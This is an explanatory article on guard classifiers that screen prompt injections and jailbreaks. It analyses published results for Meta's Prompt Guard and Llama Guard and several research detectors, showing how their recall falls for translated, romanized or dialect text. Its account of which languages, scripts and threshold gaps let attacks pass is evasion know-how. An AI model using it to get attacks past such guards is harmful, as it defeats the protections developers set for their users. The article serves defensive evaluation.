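# How prompt injection and jailbreak guard models miss attacks in other languages and scripts

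## Guard models, languages and the measures used to compare them

A guard model is a classifier that screens text entering or leaving a large language model and labels it as allowed or not. It is separate from the protected model and usually much smaller, so developers can adjust or replace it without retraining anything else. Guards exist largely because of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt to make a model drop its safety restrictions. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or developer.

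Most guards are trained on text in English and a few other widely used languages. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data for other languages often consists only of machine translations. A guard may therefore catch an attack in English but miss it when it is translated or typed in a different alphabet.

### From text to decision

An application can call a guard at several points. An input guard checks the user's message before it reaches the protected model, and the same guard or another can check the documents and tool results that the application fetches. An output guard checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The application can block a flagged request, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open input guard, also mentions logging it, routing it elsewhere and escalating it for review.

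*Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta's documentation for a small open guard model, shows in code how the model scores text. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split long documents and scan the pieces in parallel. The classifier produces a raw number for each of three labels, "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The score for a user's message is the jailbreak probability. For third-party text, which shouldn't give the model any instructions, the developer adds the injection probability to it. In Meta's example, a harmless status report from another program scores 0.02, and a similar report with a planted instruction scores 0.97.

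Developers turn a guard's score into a decision by picking a threshold, the score above which the guard flags a text. Some guards use a slightly more complex rule. The guard for Bangla (also called Bengali) that Hassan and Hossain (2026) describe in *BanglaVeilGuard* refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43. Below that threshold, it sends the prompt to review if the classifier is too unsure which of its three labels fits, and otherwise lets it pass. Hassan and Hossain chose these values on a separate development set to balance missed attacks against false alarms. They also keep a stricter setting of 0.35 for developers who would rather have more false alarms than missed attacks.

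Other guards are language models that write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of the verdict word can serve as a score.

### Attack detectors and content guards

The two kinds of guard model are attack detectors, which check for attempts to override instructions, and content guards, which check for harmful subject matter. The literature often groups both under "safety".

A content guard is meant to flag harmful requests, while an attack detector is meant to flag attempts to override the model's instructions. The message "Please ignore what I said earlier about kilometres and use miles" is harmless, so a content guard has no reason to flag it, but an attack detector may do so because the wording resembles an override. If someone asks plainly how to get into a neighbour's car without the key, a content guard should flag the question, but an attack detector should not, because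 the question leaves the model's instructions alone. Meta's documentation for a later detector, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, makes the same distinction. The label depends only on the intent to override instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful".

In practice the separation is less clean, because some content guards, like attack detectors, sometimes flag harmless text that contains words typical of injections. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three such words, to measure how often attack detectors raise false alarms. When *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran content guards on NotInject, most of the sentences passed. But the Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, and Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%.

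Test sets also combine harmful content with attacks. The one that Hassan and Hossain compiled puts harmful instructions, jailbreaks and prompt injections under a single "unsafe" label, so a developer cannot tell from a guard's overall result which of these it detects well. The distinction matters especially when assessing guards in other languages, because most of the available measurements are of content guards. A content guard's failure to catch a harmful question in Zulu is weak evidence about how an attack detector would treat a Zulu injection.

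### Languages, scripts and mixtures

A low-resource language can sensibly be defined as one with little text available for training, however many people speak it, though usage varies a good deal. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of language technology for Nigerian languages, classes over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource and notes that there is no consensus on the definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that papers define the term by social and political circumstances, human and digital resources, existing data and tools, and how much say speakers have in the technology.

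Researchers disagree about which languages are low-resource. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists Bengali, which has 228 million speakers, among the languages that researchers have called low-resourced, along with Arabic and even Chinese. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) classifies languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data exists, and counts Bengali and Thai as mid-resource, Hindi as high-resource and Zulu as low-resource. A finding about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages the testers used.

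Translation puts a request into another language. Romanization keeps the request in its original language, such as Bangla or Hindi, but spells it in the Latin alphabet. It is one form of transliteration, which means moving text from one script to another. Code-mixing, which many papers call code-switching, uses words from two or more languages in one text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats language, script and translation as separate dimensions of an attack. This separation is useful for testing because if a tester changes the language and script together and the guard fails, nobody can tell which change caused the failure. The cleanest comparisons use a parallel test set, in which the same items appear in every language or script.

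Most people who write in these forms are not attackers. Roughly 250 million people speak Bangla, and according to Kabir and colleagues they write it online in its own script, in Latin letters and in mixtures with English, Hindi or Urdu. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, so one word can be spelled several ways. Latin letters also merge distinctions that the Bangla alphabet keeps, such as vowel length, so different words can look alike. A guard therefore receives quite different tokens for what a Bangla reader would recognize as the same sentence.

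The survey by Dan and colleagues distinguishes ordinary users who write in an under-represented language and get an unsafe answer without trying to from attackers who choose the language on purpose. A developer can't simply block every unfamiliar script, because that would stop some attacks but also shut out a great many ordinary users.

### What the measures count

An invented example illustrates the main measures. A tester gives a guard 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts. The guard flags 900 of the attacks and 50 of the harmless texts.

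- Recall is the share of attacks that the guard flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Security papers often call it the true-positive rate.
- The miss rate is one minus recall, here 10%. Kabir and colleagues report it under the name "unsafe-as-safe rate".
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard wrongly flags: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks: 900 of 950, or about 95%.
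- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.92.

Unlike the first three measures, F1 depends on the mixture of attacks and harmless texts in the test set. Suppose the tester increases the number of harmless texts to 10,000, which is closer to ordinary traffic. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the guard now raises 500 false alarms, and precision drops to 64% and F1 to 0.75, although the guard has not changed. F1 scores from test sets with different mixtures are therefore not comparable. This is why Meta reports recall, false-positive rate and AUC for its first Prompt Guard.

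AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a guard scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every attack scores above every harmless text. AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it is also somewhat misleading because an application has to run at one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that production guards run at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking legitimate users. A guard can order texts well overall yet do badly at such a rate. In Meta's figures for English, the first Prompt Guard has an AUC of 0.987, but its recall is 21.2% when the threshold is set so that only 1% of harmless texts trigger it. Its successor has a slightly higher AUC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.5%.

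Some guard models leave little room to tune the threshold. The reasoning guard tested in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gives a score of zero or one 99.8% of the time, and it keeps only about a tenth of its recall when false positives are limited to 1%.

Guard models also miss many unsafe prompts in English. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that most guards err towards labelling content "safe". On ToxicChat, a set of conversational examples, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts and missed half of the unsafe ones. A high miss rate in another language is therefore informative only when compared with the same guard's miss rate in English.

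### Why an English threshold may not fit another language

Suppose a guard scores every English attack between 0.8 and 1 and every harmless English text below 0.2, and translation halves each score. Translated attacks then score between 0.4 and 0.5, and translated harmless texts score below 0.1. Within each language, every attack still scores higher than every harmless text, so the AUC is 1 in both. But with the threshold at 0.6, recall is 100% in English and zero in the translation.

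Real classifiers behave a bit like this. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that sort voice assistant requests in 51 languages by what the user wants. Like guard models, these models turn text into a probability and act on it according to a threshold. One model correctly recognized a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.9, only the English version went through automatically, and the other two went to a person. Among requests that a model got right in both English and the other language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points across three vendors' models.

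In their setting, a low probability takes up some human time, but a guard with a single threshold lets an attack with a low score through.

Setting a separate threshold for each language only partly helps. In an exploratory test of one model, Yao and colleagues found that the threshold needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. After they fitted a threshold for each language, all three models still handled more requests in English than in the average other language, by 17 to 19 points. A new threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but if the model has trouble telling the cases apart, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for another.

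Guard models can also give harmless text higher risk scores when the language or script changes. Kabir and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts in Bangla script and in Latin letters. Romanization lowered its miss rate from 57.3% to 51.8% but raised its false-positive rate from 1.0% to 19.8%, so the model flagged more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that this can happen when the training data presents a foreign language or script mainly as an attacker's disguise, because the classifier can learn to treat the script itself as a sign of danger. A miss rate for a second language should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate in that language.

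Hassan and Hossain also found that, with their guard in place, 61 to 73% of harmless prompts in regional Bangla got a refusal or a similar response, compared with 33 to 40% in standard Bangla. The gap is wide, although the samples are small and the dialect prompts are not versions of the standard ones. They suspect that the classifier treats dialect as uncertain input.

### What a successful evasion requires

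Getting past the guard is half of the job. The protected model must then understand the text and follow it. Meta makes the same point in favour of its first Prompt Guard: adding the guard means that an attack has to defeat both the classifier and the language model behind it. In symbols,

success rate = miss rate × share of missed attacks that the protected model follows.

The two factors can move in opposite directions when the language changes. In the following example all the figures are invented.

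| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate of the guard | 5% | 40% |
| Attacks that pass | 50 | 400 |
| Share of these that the model follows | 80% | 40% |
| Successful attacks | 40 | 160 |

The protected model is half as likely to follow an attack in the second language, perhaps because it understands the language poorly, but the attacker still succeeds four times as often because the guard's miss rate is eight times as high. The miss rate alone therefore overstates the added danger. If the model followed only 10% of the attacks the guard missed in the second language, 40 attacks would succeed in each language. Below 10%, fewer attacks would succeed in the second language than in the first, even though the guard misses more of them.

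Such reversals are plausible. Hassan and Hossain cite earlier work in which models refused less often in low-resource languages but sometimes gave incoherent answers, which are of little use to an attacker. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of language models' own refusals, found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

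The second factor in the formula concerns only the attacks that the guard missed, and these may differ from the rest. For instance, Meta reports that the elaborate jailbreaks most likely to defeat a language model tend to be easier for its classifier to detect. A tester who measures the guard on one set of prompts and the protected model on another, then multiplies the two averages, can therefore get a result far from the true figure. Kabir and colleagues avoid this problem by recording both outcomes for each harmful prompt and counting only the prompts that the filter passed and the model complied with.

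## What developers document about language coverage

How often a guard misses attacks in a given language depends partly on how its developer prepared it. Developers describe this in technical papers and model cards, the documentation pages published with a model. Most developers start with a base model already trained on a large amount of general text and fine-tune it, training it further on labelled examples until it works as a classifier. A language may appear in the general text, in the labelled examples or only in the tests afterwards, and the word "multilingual" on a model card can refer to any of these.

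Meta publishes two families of guards, Llama Guard for content and Prompt Guard for detecting attacks. The table lists the main versions. "The eight" refers to the languages English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

| Guard | Year | Base model | Languages named | Results outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 7B | English | None |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 8B | None | Only on its successor's card |
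| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | The eight | Scores for each language |
| Prompt Guard | 2024 | mDeBERTa-v3-base | The eight | Combined scores |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2025 | mDeBERTa-base | The eight | One combined AUC |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 2025 | DeBERTa-xsmall | The eight, for testing | One combined AUC |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | The eight | Averages |

### Llama Guard, from English to eight languages

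*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the model, which was built from Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from Anthropic's human preference data, generated responses with a Llama model, and had Meta's in-house testers label both. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompt-response pairs for fine-tuning. Because all the fine-tuning text and most of Llama 2's training text was in English, they do not guarantee the model's performance in other languages.

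For Llama Guard 2, Meta switched the base model to Llama 3 8B and relabelled the original training set under eleven categories of harm. Meta lists no supported languages on the model card and warns only that the training data may limit the model's multilingual ability.

Scores for individual languages first appear in *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's model card for the next version. Meta added human and synthetic conversations in other languages to this guard's training data. To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless multilingual prompts that language models tend to refuse. Meta then compared the new guard with the old one on an internal test set of prompts and responses.

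| Language | F1, Llama Guard 2 | F1, Llama Guard 3 | False-positive rate, Llama Guard 2 | False-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.911 | 0.943 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| German | 0.795 | 0.877 | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 0.832 | 0.871 | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Italian | 0.681 | 0.873 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Portuguese | 0.845 | 0.860 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Spanish | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
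| Thai | 0.822 | 0.834 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

F1 rose sharply in Italian but not at all in Spanish. The new guard had a higher false positive rate than Llama Guard 2 in French, Portuguese and Spanish, although Meta says it performs better "with much lower false positive rates". Meta's claim does hold against GPT-4, which flagged between 12% and 21% of the harmless texts, depending on the language, when Meta prompted it to do the same job. The F1 scores don't reliably show which language the guard handles best, because the share of unsafe texts may differ between the languages' test sets.

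The table omits English because Meta's main English score, an F1 of 0.939, covers only responses. A fairer comparison appears further down the card, among figures Meta published to show that compressing the model does little harm.

| | Recall, English | Recall, multilingual | False-positive rate, English | False-positive rate, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 94.3% | 89.9% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
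| Responses | 93.1% | 80.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The miss rate of Meta's guard on prompts rises from 5.7% in English to 10.1% in the multilingual set. On responses it rises from 6.9% to 19.5%, so language seems to matter more when the guard checks responses than when it checks prompts. The false-positive rates barely differ between English and the multilingual set, so a stricter or looser threshold is unlikely to explain much of the increase. Compression also lowered recall on responses by 2.0 percentage points in the multilingual set, compared with 0.6 in English.

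Llama Guard 4 supports the same languages as its predecessor. Meta cut Llama 4 Scout down to 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on data from the earlier guards plus new multilingual examples, some from expert annotators and some translated from English. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the guard catches 69% of unsafe responses in English and an average of 43% in the other seven languages. Its false-positive rate is 11% in English and 3% in the others.

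Llama Guard 4 flags less text outside English, both harmful and harmless. Part of the gap in recall may therefore come from a threshold that is too high for these languages, and the rest from difficulty in telling harmful text from harmless text. The model card doesn't report AUC or recall at a matched false-positive rate, so readers can't use it to work out how large each part is. It also doesn't give scores for individual languages, and an average of 43% could hide a language in which the guard does much worse.

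Meta also lists the changes since Llama Guard 3, which imply that the older guard's recall on the same test was 65% in English and 45% in other languages. The gap between English and the other languages therefore grew from 20 points to 26 in the newer guard. Llama Guard 3's own card reports a much higher recall of 80.5% for responses outside English. Meta does not explain the discrepancy, but it probably used different test items. A developer who relied on the 80.5% figure would expect the guard to miss about one unsafe response in five, while the 45% figure implies that it misses more than half.

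Coverage is even narrower for prompts that contain an image. Meta says in *Model Cards & Prompt formats* that the accompanying text should be in English, and it leaves developers to test other languages.

### What the list of eight leaves out

Meta designed Llama Guard 3 to accompany the Llama 3.1 models, and it tested both versions of Prompt Guard in the same eight languages. The list suits developers whose users write in western European languages. Six of the eight use the Latin alphabet, and all but Thai are Indo-European.

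Meta's list omits Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Indonesian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Bangla, Urdu, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Hindi and Thai are the only languages tested in a non-Latin script, so there is no published figure for text in Cyrillic, Arabic script or Chinese characters. Kabir and colleagues measured a 57.3% miss rate for Llama Guard 3 in Bangla script, but Meta had made no claims about that language.

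The list also doesn't specify the script for each language. "Hindi" presumably means Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, but many Hindi speakers type it in Latin letters or mix it with English. A developer can't infer from a good Hindi score that the guard would recognize the same attack in Latin letters.

A guard model may still detect attacks in languages its documentation doesn't list. Prompt Guard's multilingual base model was trained on text in many languages that Meta did not test, and some of what the guard learned from attacks in English or French may carry over to them. A developer would have to measure how much carries over.

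### The first Prompt Guard

Meta built the first Prompt Guard on mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. Both are small models used to classify text rather than generate it. mDeBERTa has 86 million parameters in its main network and 192 million in the table that turns tokens into numbers, which has to cover the vocabulary of many languages. Meta says mDeBERTa "significantly" improved results on the multilingual test over DeBERTa, but does not say by how much.

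Meta's entry for the guard in Microsoft's model catalogue is inconsistent about language coverage. It lists "1 Language", but according to the same page, Meta trained the guard on English and non-English attacks and tested it in eight languages.

Meta tested the guard on a set of English jailbreaks from a source it had not used in training, and on a multilingual version of that set made by machine translation. Recall fell from 97.5% on the English set to 91.5% on the multilingual one, which means the share of attacks missed rose from 2.5% to 8.5%. The false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 5.3%, and the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.959. Because both kinds of error became more common, changing the threshold could not have recovered all of the lost performance.

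The multilingual figures probably overstate the guard's performance outside English a little. Meta describes the set as covering "8 additional languages" but counts English among them. If each language made up an eighth of the attacks and recall in English was again 97.5%, average recall in the other seven was about 90.6%.

The card also has results for instructions planted in documents, the case closest to a real prompt injection. The guard caught 71.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Meta combined the results for English and other languages into one figure, so the card doesn't show how many of the misses had to do with language.

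### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes the second generation, which comes in two sizes. The larger model again uses mDeBERTa and has 86 million parameters in its main network. The smaller one has 22 million and uses DeBERTa-xsmall, which lacks multilingual pretraining. On the same graphics chip, the larger model classifies a 512-token text in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.3.

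The difference in base model shows up in languages other than English. On Meta's benchmark, the larger model's AUC falls only from 0.998 in English to 0.995 in other languages, while the smaller model's falls from 0.995 to 0.942. An AUC of 0.942 means that the model scores the harmless text higher than the attack in 5.8% of random pairs, compared with 0.5% in English. Chennabasappa and colleagues think the likely cause is the lack of multilingual pretraining, and say that no stronger multilingual base model of this size existed. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, therefore suggests the small model for developers who handle only English text.

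That advice is easy to miss. Meta states on the card that it evaluated both models in all eight languages, and someone who reads only that sentence could mistake the small model for a multilingual detector. An application intended only for English may also receive attacks in other languages, since the attacker chooses the language.

Meta also changed the training objective. A classifier of this kind normally learns by minimizing cross-entropy, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the correct labels. Meta added a penalty based on "energy", a quantity adapted from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In its standard form,

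energy = −log(eᵇ + eᵐ),

where b and m are the raw numbers that the model produces for "benign" and "malicious". Suppose the model gives a harmless prompt b = 2 and m = −2. Its probability for "benign" is then already 98%, and the energy is about −2. If training pushes the numbers to 8 and −8, the probability gets closer to 100% and the energy drops to −8. Cross-entropy always rewards that push a little, even when the label is already right. Meta penalizes large negative energies on harmless prompts, so that the model does not fit the harmless examples in its training data too closely.

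A guard model that fits its training examples too closely may give very high risk scores to harmless text that looks different from them. A developer who wants few false alarms then has to raise the threshold above those scores, and the model misses the many attacks that score below it. Meta credits its new training objective with the large rise in English recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The objective could also help with text in other languages, which may be unfamiliar to the model in a similar way, but Meta has published no comparable figure for them.

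Chennabasappa and colleagues modified the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to resist attacks that insert spaces or break up words so that a familiar phrase turns into unfamiliar pieces. A romanized sentence also produces unfamiliar tokens, but it contains no stray spaces to remove, and the fix is not meant for it.

Meta dropped the separate "injection" label in Prompt Guard 2. The first version applied it to text that contained out-of-place instructions, even polite ones. Version 2 labels text only as benign or malicious, and "malicious" requires an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the broader label caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. For attacks without an explicit override attempt, they recommend AlignmentCheck, which uses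 a larger language model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. AlignmentCheck examines the agent's reasoning and actions, not the web page or email behind them, so the language of a planted instruction may affect it less, though this is conjecture.

This change affects how to interpret tests in other languages. A planted sentence that asks an assistant to recommend a certain product is a prompt injection, but if it contains no override, version 2 is not meant to flag it in any language. If a tester translates the sentence into Thai and the guard lets it through, the miss is evidence of a weakness in Thai only if the guard caught the English version. Meta advises developers to move to version 2, which it calls a drop-in replacement "for all use cases", but a developer who used the old injection label to screen web pages loses that function.

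### What the AUC figures leave open

For attacks outside English, Meta has published one number for each version of Prompt Guard on the newer benchmark: an AUC of 0.983 for version 1, 0.995 for the 86M model and 0.942 for the 22M model. A model with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. In English, version 1 has an AUC of 0.987 but catches only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

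The two English figures are compatible because AUC covers every possible threshold. It is the area under the curve of the guard's recall plotted against its false-positive rate, with both scales running from 0 to 1. False-positive rates below 1%, where many applications have to operate, span only 0.01 of their scale, so a guard that caught no attacks in that range would lose just 0.01 of its AUC there.

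Version 1 has an AUC of 0.987, which is 0.013 short of perfect. It misses 78.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at least that many at stricter thresholds, so false-positive rates below 1% account for at least 0.788 × 0.01, or about 0.008, of the shortfall. That leaves at most 0.005 for the other 99% of the plot, where the guard misses about one attack in 200 on average. Its high AUC therefore comes mostly from thresholds that few developers could tolerate, and it performs poorly at the ones they need.

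The same reasoning gives a lower limit on recall when only the AUC is known:

recall at a 1% false-positive rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) ÷ 0.01.

If the right-hand side is negative, the AUC guarantees nothing. In the table, the two columns of limits apply this formula to Meta's figures.

| Model | AUC, English | Lowest possible recall | Reported recall | AUC, multilingual | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
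| Version 1 | 0.987 | 0% | 21.2% | 0.983 | 0% |
| Version 2 86M | 0.998 | 80% | 97.5% | 0.995 | 50% |
| Version 2 22M | 0.995 | 50% | 88.7% | 0.942 | 0% |

Reported recall in English is well above the limit in every row, and the same may well be true in other languages. The 22M model has the same AUC in English as the 86M model has in the multilingual test, and it catches 88.7% of the English attacks. But two curves with equal areas can have different shapes, so on the published evidence, the 86M model could catch anywhere from about half to nearly all of the multilingual attacks at this setting.

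A combined score can also hide poor performance in one language. Suppose that each of the eight languages supplies an equal share of the attacks and that the guard ranks attacks perfectly in seven of them. A combined AUC of 0.995 would then mean an AUC of 0.96 in the eighth, because (7 × 1 + 0.96) ÷ 8 = 0.995. In that language, the guard could miss every attack at a 1% false-positive rate. Under the same assumptions, the 22M model's combined AUC of 0.942 would mean 0.54 in one language, barely better than guessing. Such uneven results are unlikely, but a developer with users in Thailand has no published Thai figure to rule them out.

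The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't inspect the items or repeat the test. Chennabasappa and colleagues made the multilingual part by translating the English set automatically. A bad translation can garble an attack until it would no longer work, yet the guard is still marked wrong for letting it through. A translation can also stay closer to English phrasing than what a native speaker would write, which may make the attack easier to recognize.

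The measured loss outside English also depends heavily on the test set. On its original card, the first Prompt Guard has an AUC of 0.975 in English and 0.959 on the multilingual set. On the newer benchmark it scores 0.987 and 0.983, so the apparent loss shrinks from 0.016 to 0.004. Meta's documents also give slightly different English AUCs for the 86M model, 0.98 in the paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues and 0.998 on the card. The card's figure is more plausible, since the lower one would mean that the model ranks translated attacks better than the English originals.

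### How other developers describe their coverage

NVIDIA (2025) lists nine supported languages for a content guard based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: English, Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai. Llama Guard 3 comes from the same generation of Llama models, but NVIDIA's list adds Mandarin, Japanese and Arabic and omits Italian and Portuguese. The languages on a model card evidently reflect what the developer chose to train and test, not just the base model.

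The 2026 model card for NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, an open model with about 140 million parameters, is unusually clear about its limits for an attack detector. The model is unrelated to Meta's Prompt Guard. NeuralTrust trained and evaluated it in Catalan, English, French, Galician, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The company says the multilingual base model can process other languages, but performance in them "has not been established". All nine languages use the Latin alphabet, so the detector has no documented coverage of any other script.

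Only English, French, German and Spanish appear on all three developers' lists. Together, the lists cover 14 languages, but Arabic, Japanese and Mandarin are listed only for a content guard, not an attack detector. Russian, Indonesian, Bangla and Swahili are on none of the lists.

Even in a tested language, a published threshold can fail on new data, as NeuralTrust's model shows. The company set the threshold so that at most 1% of the harmless texts in its own validation data would trigger an alarm, which corresponds to a jailbreak probability of about 0.21. On the company's own test data, recall was 99.4%. NeuralTrust then tried the model on nine outside benchmarks, five of which contain harmless texts. On those five, the false-positive rate ranged from 9.4% to 83.4%. It was 33.9% on NotInject, a set of harmless sentences with words typical of injections.

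NeuralTrust doesn't break these results down by language, so there is no way to compare Catalan with English. The results do show how far a threshold can drift when the texts change, as they do considerably with a new language or script. The company advises developers to recalibrate the threshold on traffic that represents their own application. For a guard that serves several languages, that means collecting enough harmless text in each one to measure a false alarm rate as low as 1%. In a sample of 100 harmless Galician messages, for example, a 1% limit allows only one false alarm.

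## Tests of attack detectors on translated attacks

Meta's figures for Prompt Guard come from its own test sets and combine the languages into one score. Outside tests could provide results for each language, but very few cover attack detectors. Two papers test them on non-English attacks, one from 2024 in five languages and one from 2026 in Bangla. A third paper covers ten languages, but its defences judge the protected model's answers, not the attacks.

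### Five languages in GenTel-Safe

*GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector, GenTel-Shield, and a benchmark of 84,812 attacks and about as many harmless prompts. The attacks are jailbreaks, goal hijacking (replacing the task that the application set) and prompt leaking (getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions). Li and colleagues then used Google Translate to translate the attacks into Chinese, Japanese, French, Spanish and German. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because Meta has since replaced the version of Prompt Guard in it.

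On the translated jailbreaks, GenTel-Shield's accuracy was close to 100% in every language except German. On goal hijacking, a detector from ProtectAI beat it in French, Spanish and German. Lakera's commercial detector did well on French jailbreaks but worse on those in the other languages. Li and colleagues give exact figures only for prompt leaking and show the other results in bar charts. The table compares the prompt leaking figures with the English results and includes Hyperion, another open detector.

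| Detector | Recall, English | Accuracy, English | Accuracy after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenTel-Shield | 96.4% | 97.9% | 97.4% (Chinese) |
| ProtectAI | 82.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% (Spanish) |
| Hyperion | 86.2% | 90.9% | 77.9% (Japanese) |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 50.3% | 44.5% (German), 71.0% (Japanese) |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly. Half of the English texts are harmless, but Li and colleagues don't say whether the translated sets also include harmless ones. If those sets contain only attacks, accuracy equals recall, and Prompt Guard's recall fell from 100% in English to 44.5% in German. If they include harmless texts, the right comparison is with Prompt Guard's English accuracy of 50.3%, and it did slightly worse in German and much better in Japanese.

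The first reading is more likely, because Li and colleagues use accuracy elsewhere for sets made up only of attacks, and because accuracy below 50% on a balanced set would mean that the guard flagged harmless prompts more often than attacks. Under either reading, the paper gives no false-positive rate for any translation. ProtectAI's detector scored higher in Spanish than in English whichever English column is used, but it may have flagged Spanish text more readily, harmless or not.

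Prompt Guard's recall of 100% and accuracy of 50.3% on a balanced English set imply that it also flagged about 99% of the harmless prompts. In another English test, Li and colleagues mixed 1,405 jailbreak prompts with 9,500 ordinary instructions. They list a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 13.1% for Prompt Guard, but these figures match their reported accuracy only if they are swapped. If they are swapped, the guard flagged about 90% of the ordinary instructions, whereas Meta reported a false-positive rate of 3.9% on its own English set.

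The most likely explanation is the old "injection" label, which covered any out-of-place instruction and was not meant for a user's own messages. Li and colleagues don't say which labels they counted as attacks, but if they counted both, almost any request would have been counted as an attack. The drop in German would then mainly mean that the guard classified fewer German sentences as instructions. The 44.5% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many German attacks the guard would miss at the setting Meta recommends.

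Li and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, since they built one of the detectors, wrote the benchmark and chose how to run the competing detectors. All five target languages have plenty of training text, so the results don't show how well the detectors work in low-resource languages.

### Planted instructions in English and Bangla

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) test instructions planted in documents. They started from BIPIA, an English benchmark of such attacks, and inserted attack texts at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, question-answering passages, abstracts and code. They used NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, to translate both the attacks and the documents into Bangla. The resulting dataset has about 1.43 million samples. To prevent leaks between training and testing, they kept both language versions of a document on the same side of the split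 and used different attack categories on each side.

Their detector combines two classifiers. The first is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They left its original weights alone and trained a small set of added weights for the task, a technique called LoRA. The second classifier has no notion of meaning. It counts sequences of one to three characters, gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection (a scheme known as TF-IDF), and turns the result into a probability. The hybrid detector averages the two probabilities:

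p = α × p(language model) + (1 − α) × p(character counts).

Muhtadi and Tazwar tried 21 values of α between 0 and 1 on validation data and fixed the best one before running the test.

The paper gives precision and recall but no false-positive rates. Working these out requires the ratio of attacks to harmless items in the test set, which Muhtadi and Tazwar put at about ten to one. Their own results imply a different ratio. One of the models they compare, an English-only DeBERTa, flagged every text. Its accuracy of 71.43% must therefore equal the share of attacks in the set, which is 2.5 attacks for each harmless item. The false-positive rate is then

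2.5 × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For the hybrid, this is 2.5 × 0.8915 × 0.0486 ÷ 0.9514, or about 11%.

| Detector | Recall | F1 | AUC | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 89% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 11% |
| Language model alone | 98% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 53% |
| Character counts alone (best version) | 65% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 10% |
| English-only DeBERTa | 100% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 100% |

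An F1 of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging everything already scores 0.83. The language model on its own catches nearly all the attacks but also flags about half of the harmless documents. The hybrid is far better, but if one document in a hundred contained an attack, its false-positive rate of 11% would produce about 13 false alarms for each attack it caught.

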